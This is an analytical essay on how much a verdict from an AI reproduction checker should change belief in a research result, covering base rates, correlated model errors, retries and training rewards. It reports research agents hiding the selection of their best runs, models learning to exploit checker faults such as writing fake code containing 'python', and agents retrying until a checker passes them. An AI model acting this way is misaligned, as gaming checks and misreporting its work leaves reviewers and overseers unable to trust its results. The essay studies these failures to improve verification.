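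Executable code is a partial defence against all of this. Anyone can read the line in the script that starts from 0.85, so it doesn't matter which model found it or whether that model was rewarded for reporting it. Agents' research is easier to check than human research in this respect, and checkers have become good at finding faults that are visible in the files. But no single line of code can confirm a claim that FabScore marks as verified, or a conclusion that three agents find convincing. To rely on either, a reader needs to know how often the checker accepts bad results, and nobody has measured that for most checkers.

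## How much should a verdict change belief in a result?

A checker that rarely errs will still produce many false confirmations if most of the results it checks are unsound. The value of its verdict therefore depends on the share of those results that are sound (the base rate) as well as on its error rates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these numbers.

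Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of sound results that the checker confirms, and *f* its false confirmation rate. Of all the results it checks, a share *bs* are sound and confirmed, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are unsound and confirmed. It follows that:

- the chance that a confirmed result is sound is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)
- the chance that an unconfirmed result is unsound is (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *s*))

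The table shows how much a verdict from a hypothetical checker should change belief in a result, at two base rates and two false confirmation rates. The checker confirms 60% of sound results.

| Base rate | False confirmation rate | Confirmed results that are sound | Unconfirmed results that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 93% | 49% |
| 30% | 10% | 72% | 84% |
| 70% | 30% | 82% | 43% |
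| 30% | 30% | 46% | 80% |

Suppose 700 of 1,000 results are sound, and the checker confirms 60% of the sound results and wrongly confirms 10% of the unsound ones. It then confirms 420 sound results and 30 unsound ones, leaving 280 sound and 270 unsound results unconfirmed. An unconfirmed result therefore has about a 51% chance of being sound.

A false confirmation rate of 30% is realistic. Claude Code gave a number for 37% of the impossible questions in SocSci-Repro-Bench when it had access to the paper. PaperRepro had a lower rate, wrongly confirming 15% of unsound social-science papers. If 70% of the papers it checked were sound, 91% of its confirmations would be right, although the sample is small and the true figure could be anywhere from 80% to 98%.

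### How much evidence is in a confirmation?

By Bayes' rule, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a result is sound by *s* / *f*, where *s* is the probability that the checker confirms a sound result and *f* is the probability that it confirms an unsound one. For the hypothetical checker at its lower error rate, this multiplier is 6, so odds of 7 to 3 become 42 to 3, a probability of 93%. At the higher error rate, the multiplier is only 2.

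Some checks have a multiplier close to 1. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether numbers in papers written by AI agents could be traced to the experiments they were supposed to describe. An obvious test is to look for each number anywhere in the agent's result files. This test accepted essentially all the traceable numbers, but also 87–95% of the untraceable ones, because most of those were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Passing it would raise a 70% belief to 73% at most.

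The team's own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the file. It then tests whether slightly different, made-up values would match as well. People judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers (92%) to be traceable. They also judged most of the uncertified numbers to be traceable, an estimated 57% in one sample and 72% in another. Treating "not certified" as "false" would therefore have been wrong more often than right.

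The 92% also depends on the base rate. Roughly 70–77% of the numbers in these papers were traceable. If only 30% had been, a checker with the same error rates would have been right in about 60–70% of its certifications.

### Refuted or just unconfirmed?

Separating inconclusive verdicts from refutations makes both more useful. The table shows a hypothetical split of the invented checker's unconfirmed results into these two groups, again assuming that 700 of 1,000 results are sound.

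| Verdict | Sound | Unsound | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 420 | 30 | 7% |
| Inconclusive | 210 | 120 | 36% |
| Not reproduced | 70 | 150 | 68% |

An inconclusive verdict should barely change belief in a result, since it raises the chance that the result is unsound only from 30% to 36%. A refutation raises it to 68%, but that increase disappears if the agent reports its own crashes and timeouts as refutations.

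Press coverage tends to merge failed and inconclusive reproductions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, completed reproductions of 105 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, and that only 8 of the papers had more than 80% of their claims reproduced. The article presents the other 97 as failures, but the problems it lists include missing files, broken dependencies and public models that are no longer available, which would make the results for many of the claims inconclusive.

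### A stricter rule for saying yes

Asking an agent for stronger evidence makes its confirmations more reliable but its refusals to confirm less informative. The clearest measurement comes from simulated finance data, where the truth is known. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents series of monthly returns with eight possible predictors and asked whether the predictors could beat a forecast based on the historical average. In the 110 datasets where the predictors had no predictive value, the agents said yes 16–44% of the time, while a conventional statistical test gave a false positive 8% of the time.

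Liu then added a sentence telling the three commercial agents to say yes only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. The last two columns below assume that half the datasets contain a weak signal.

| Agent | "Yes" without a signal | "Yes" with a signal | "Yes" verdicts that are right | Other verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
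| Claude Opus 5.5, no rule | 34% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5% rule | 3% | 45% | 94% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, no rule | 20% | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 5% rule | 0% | 6% | 100% | 52% |

Under the rule, Sol said yes only five times and was right each time, but it missed almost every real signal, so a "no" from Sol was almost no evidence that a signal was absent. The rule was worth adding for Opus but not for Sol. Nobody could have predicted this from their error rates without the rule, so users need to measure an agent's error rates under the instructions they plan to give it.

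In the same study, some prompts included a sentence saying that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and others included one saying that forecasting was very unlikely to work. On the same datasets, Opus answered yes 61% of the time after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one. Its verdict therefore already reflected the prompt writer's view of how likely a signal was. A reader who then uses that same view as the prior in Bayes' rule counts it twice, so it is better not to tell a checker how plausible a result seems.

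### What does repetition buy?

Suppose three checkers each wrongly confirm 10% of unsound results. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly confirm the same unsound result 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each checker's errors come from a common cause that fools all three, all three will wrongly confirm it about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. Adding more checkers like these would hardly lower that figure.

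Three confirmations can be weaker evidence than one. If each checker independently confirms 60% of sound results, all three will confirm only 22% of them. With the common cause and a base rate of 70%, a unanimous confirmation is right 91% of the time, compared with 93% for a single checker. In practice, checkers probably also succeed on the same easy papers. If they always did, a unanimous confirmation would be right 97% of the time, still well below the 99.8% that full independence would give.

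Agents can share an error that doesn't come from their models. A faulty scoring script, for example, will mislead every agent that reruns it, so having one agent rebuild the method from the paper would be more useful than having five agents rerun the code.

Agreement between repeated runs of one checker mostly measures its consistency. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 submissions for research integrity. Each judge agreed with its own earlier decisions on at least 93% of the criteria, but the two judges agreed on only 82%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. One judge passed 6 submissions and the other passed 12. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the disagreement may not come only from the models.

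In Liu's simulations, the three commercial agents each analysed some datasets three times. On datasets without a signal, Opus gave the same answer all three times in 80% of cases. An agent that said yes at random 34% of the time would be that consistent in only 33% of cases. Most of Opus's errors therefore came from misleading patterns in the data, so rerunning it would not remove those errors.

Switching to a different model helps less than one might hope:

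- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
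- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to science questions with high confidence.
- Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, cite a finding that nine leading AI judges carry about as much information as two independent votes.

None of these tests involved reproducing a machine-learning paper. In the ICML challenge, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, according to Abid, but nobody knows how many of the results that teams agreed on were wrong.

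Checkers that work in different ways may make more independent errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their rule-based checker with a language model given the same evidence. Of 35 untraceable numbers, the rule-based checker accepted 6 and the model accepted 11, but only 1 number was accepted by both. If their errors were independent, both would have accepted about 2. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. The samples are small, but this is the best result for combining two checkers in any of these studies.

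### When the researcher can try again

Everything so far assumes that the checker tests each result once. But a research agent can vary an experiment until the checker passes it. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, 30 of them sound. Each attempt at a sound idea has a 60% chance of passing and each attempt at an unsound one has a 10% chance, independent of earlier attempts. The agent drops an idea after a fixed number of failures.

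| Attempts allowed per idea | Sound ideas that pass | Unsound ideas that pass | False share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 7 | 28% |
| 5 | 30 | 29 | 49% |
| 10 | 30 | 46 | 60% |
| 20 | 30 | 61 | 67% |

The checker's error rate per attempt stays the same, but the share of confirmed ideas that are unsound more than doubles. With unlimited attempts, that share would reach 70%, the same as with no checking. Keeping the chance of passing an unsound idea at 10% over ten attempts would require a false confirmation rate of about 1% per attempt.

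Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, analysed a similar problem in programming, where a model writes new solutions until one passes the tests. Suppose that 5% of its solutions to a hard problem are correct, and that the tests pass every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones. The first solution to pass is correct only 34% of the time, whether it was the second attempt or the fiftieth. More attempts produce passing solutions to more of the hard problems, but most of those solutions are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm from wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

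Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study, InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. After Owen removed the selection that the rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

A checker that sees only the winning run cannot correct for the other attempts. It needs a complete record of them, which most of the systems Ding and colleagues examined did not release. With such a record, a checker could rerun the winning setup with new seeds and judge it on those results alone. As another precaution, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) suggests measuring a verifier's errors before deciding how many attempts to make and how much to rely on the verifier.

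### Deciding what to publish

If a journal or conference blocks papers based on an agent's verdict, a false refutation keeps out sound work and may damage the authors' reputations. A false confirmation leads to an unsound result being published with a mark of approval. Blocking makes sense when the probability that the result is unsound, multiplied by the harm of publishing it, exceeds the probability that it is sound, multiplied by the harm of blocking it.

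If 70% of the results given to the invented checker are sound, blocking every unconfirmed result is justified only if publishing an unsound result is at least as harmful as blocking a sound one. Blocking only refuted results is justified even if blocking a sound result is twice as harmful as publishing an unsound one. If 30% are sound, which might be the case for large numbers of unreviewed papers by agents, blocking every unconfirmed result is justified unless blocking a sound result is more than five times as harmful as publishing an unsound one.

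False refutations are probably the more harmful error at a conference that receives mostly sound work, because they hurt authors immediately, while a published mistake can still be corrected. False confirmations are worse when many others will build on the result or when it affects a safety decision. In either case, requiring papers to pass an agent's check gives authors a reason to resubmit until they pass, so the organisers have to limit or count the attempts.

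### Choosing what people should recheck

An imperfect checker is easiest to defend when people use it only to choose which results to check first. Rechecking is expensive. 机器之心 gives a median cost of about $8,900 for fully reproducing one of the ICML papers, and more than $100,000 for 17 of them. By comparison, the average agent run in RECLAIM cost about $12.

Suppose each recheck costs $8,900 and always gives the right answer. If people recheck results at random from the batch of 1,000, 30% will be unsound, so each unsound result they find will cost about $30,000. If they recheck only the 220 results that the agent refuted, they will find 150 unsound ones at about $13,000 each. Running the agent on the whole batch adds about $80 to that $13,000. The agent therefore cuts the cost of finding an unsound result by more than half, even though about a third of its refutations are wrong.

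The saving is larger when the agent's evidence is easy to check. Falck and colleagues paid researchers, who could read the code and logs, £150 per task to rank three or six reproduction attempts. According to Iversen and colleagues, about half of the discrepancies that AuditOwl reports come with a check that a person can run. If £150 paid for an adequate check, checking all 220 refutations would cost £33,000 instead of nearly $2 million.

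False confirmations do more harm here than false refutations, because a false refutation wastes only one recheck, while an unsound result that is confirmed moves to the back of the queue and may never be looked at again. Organisers can guard against this by also rechecking some confirmed results at random. In the invented batch, a random 50 of the 450 confirmations would contain about three unsound results. If the organisers found 15, they would know that the checker is much worse than they thought.

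Ranking agents is also easier for a checker than deciding which submissions pass. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two judges disagreed about how many submissions should pass, but they ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order.

### Rewarding an agent in training

Developers who use a checker's verdicts as training rewards can judge the checker by *J* = *s* − *f*, the share of good attempts it rewards minus the share of bad attempts it rewards. The invented checker has a *J* of 0.5. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training on a checker with random errors still works when *J* is above zero, though more slowly, and makes the model worse when *J* is below zero.

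This is good news for imperfect checkers, but only if the model can't learn to cause the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic problems and planted different faults in the checker:

- When it rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker.
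- When it accepted answers that were nearly right, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The models then had little reason to improve.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake code with an arbitrary answer. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after normal training, by Gupta and Joshi's account.

A reproduction checker could have similar faults. If it is too strict about logs, agents trained with it would mostly learn to keep better logs. If its tolerance is wide, they would learn to get close to the paper's number, and if an impressive report can fool it, they would learn to write impressive reports. False confirmations are usually the more harmful error in training because agents can learn to produce more of them.

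The checker's error rate can also rise as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. If the invented checker's false confirmation rate rose from 10% to 60%, its *J* would be zero, and its rewards would no longer distinguish sound results from unsound ones.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested training with weak but informative sets of software tests, and the models did not learn to exploit the gaps in them. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which the average scores did not show. A developer who trains a research agent against a reproduction checker would need people to recheck a random sample of the highest-scoring attempts for the same problem throughout training. If the share of unsound results in these samples grows while the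 scores keep rising, the agent is learning to exploit the checker.
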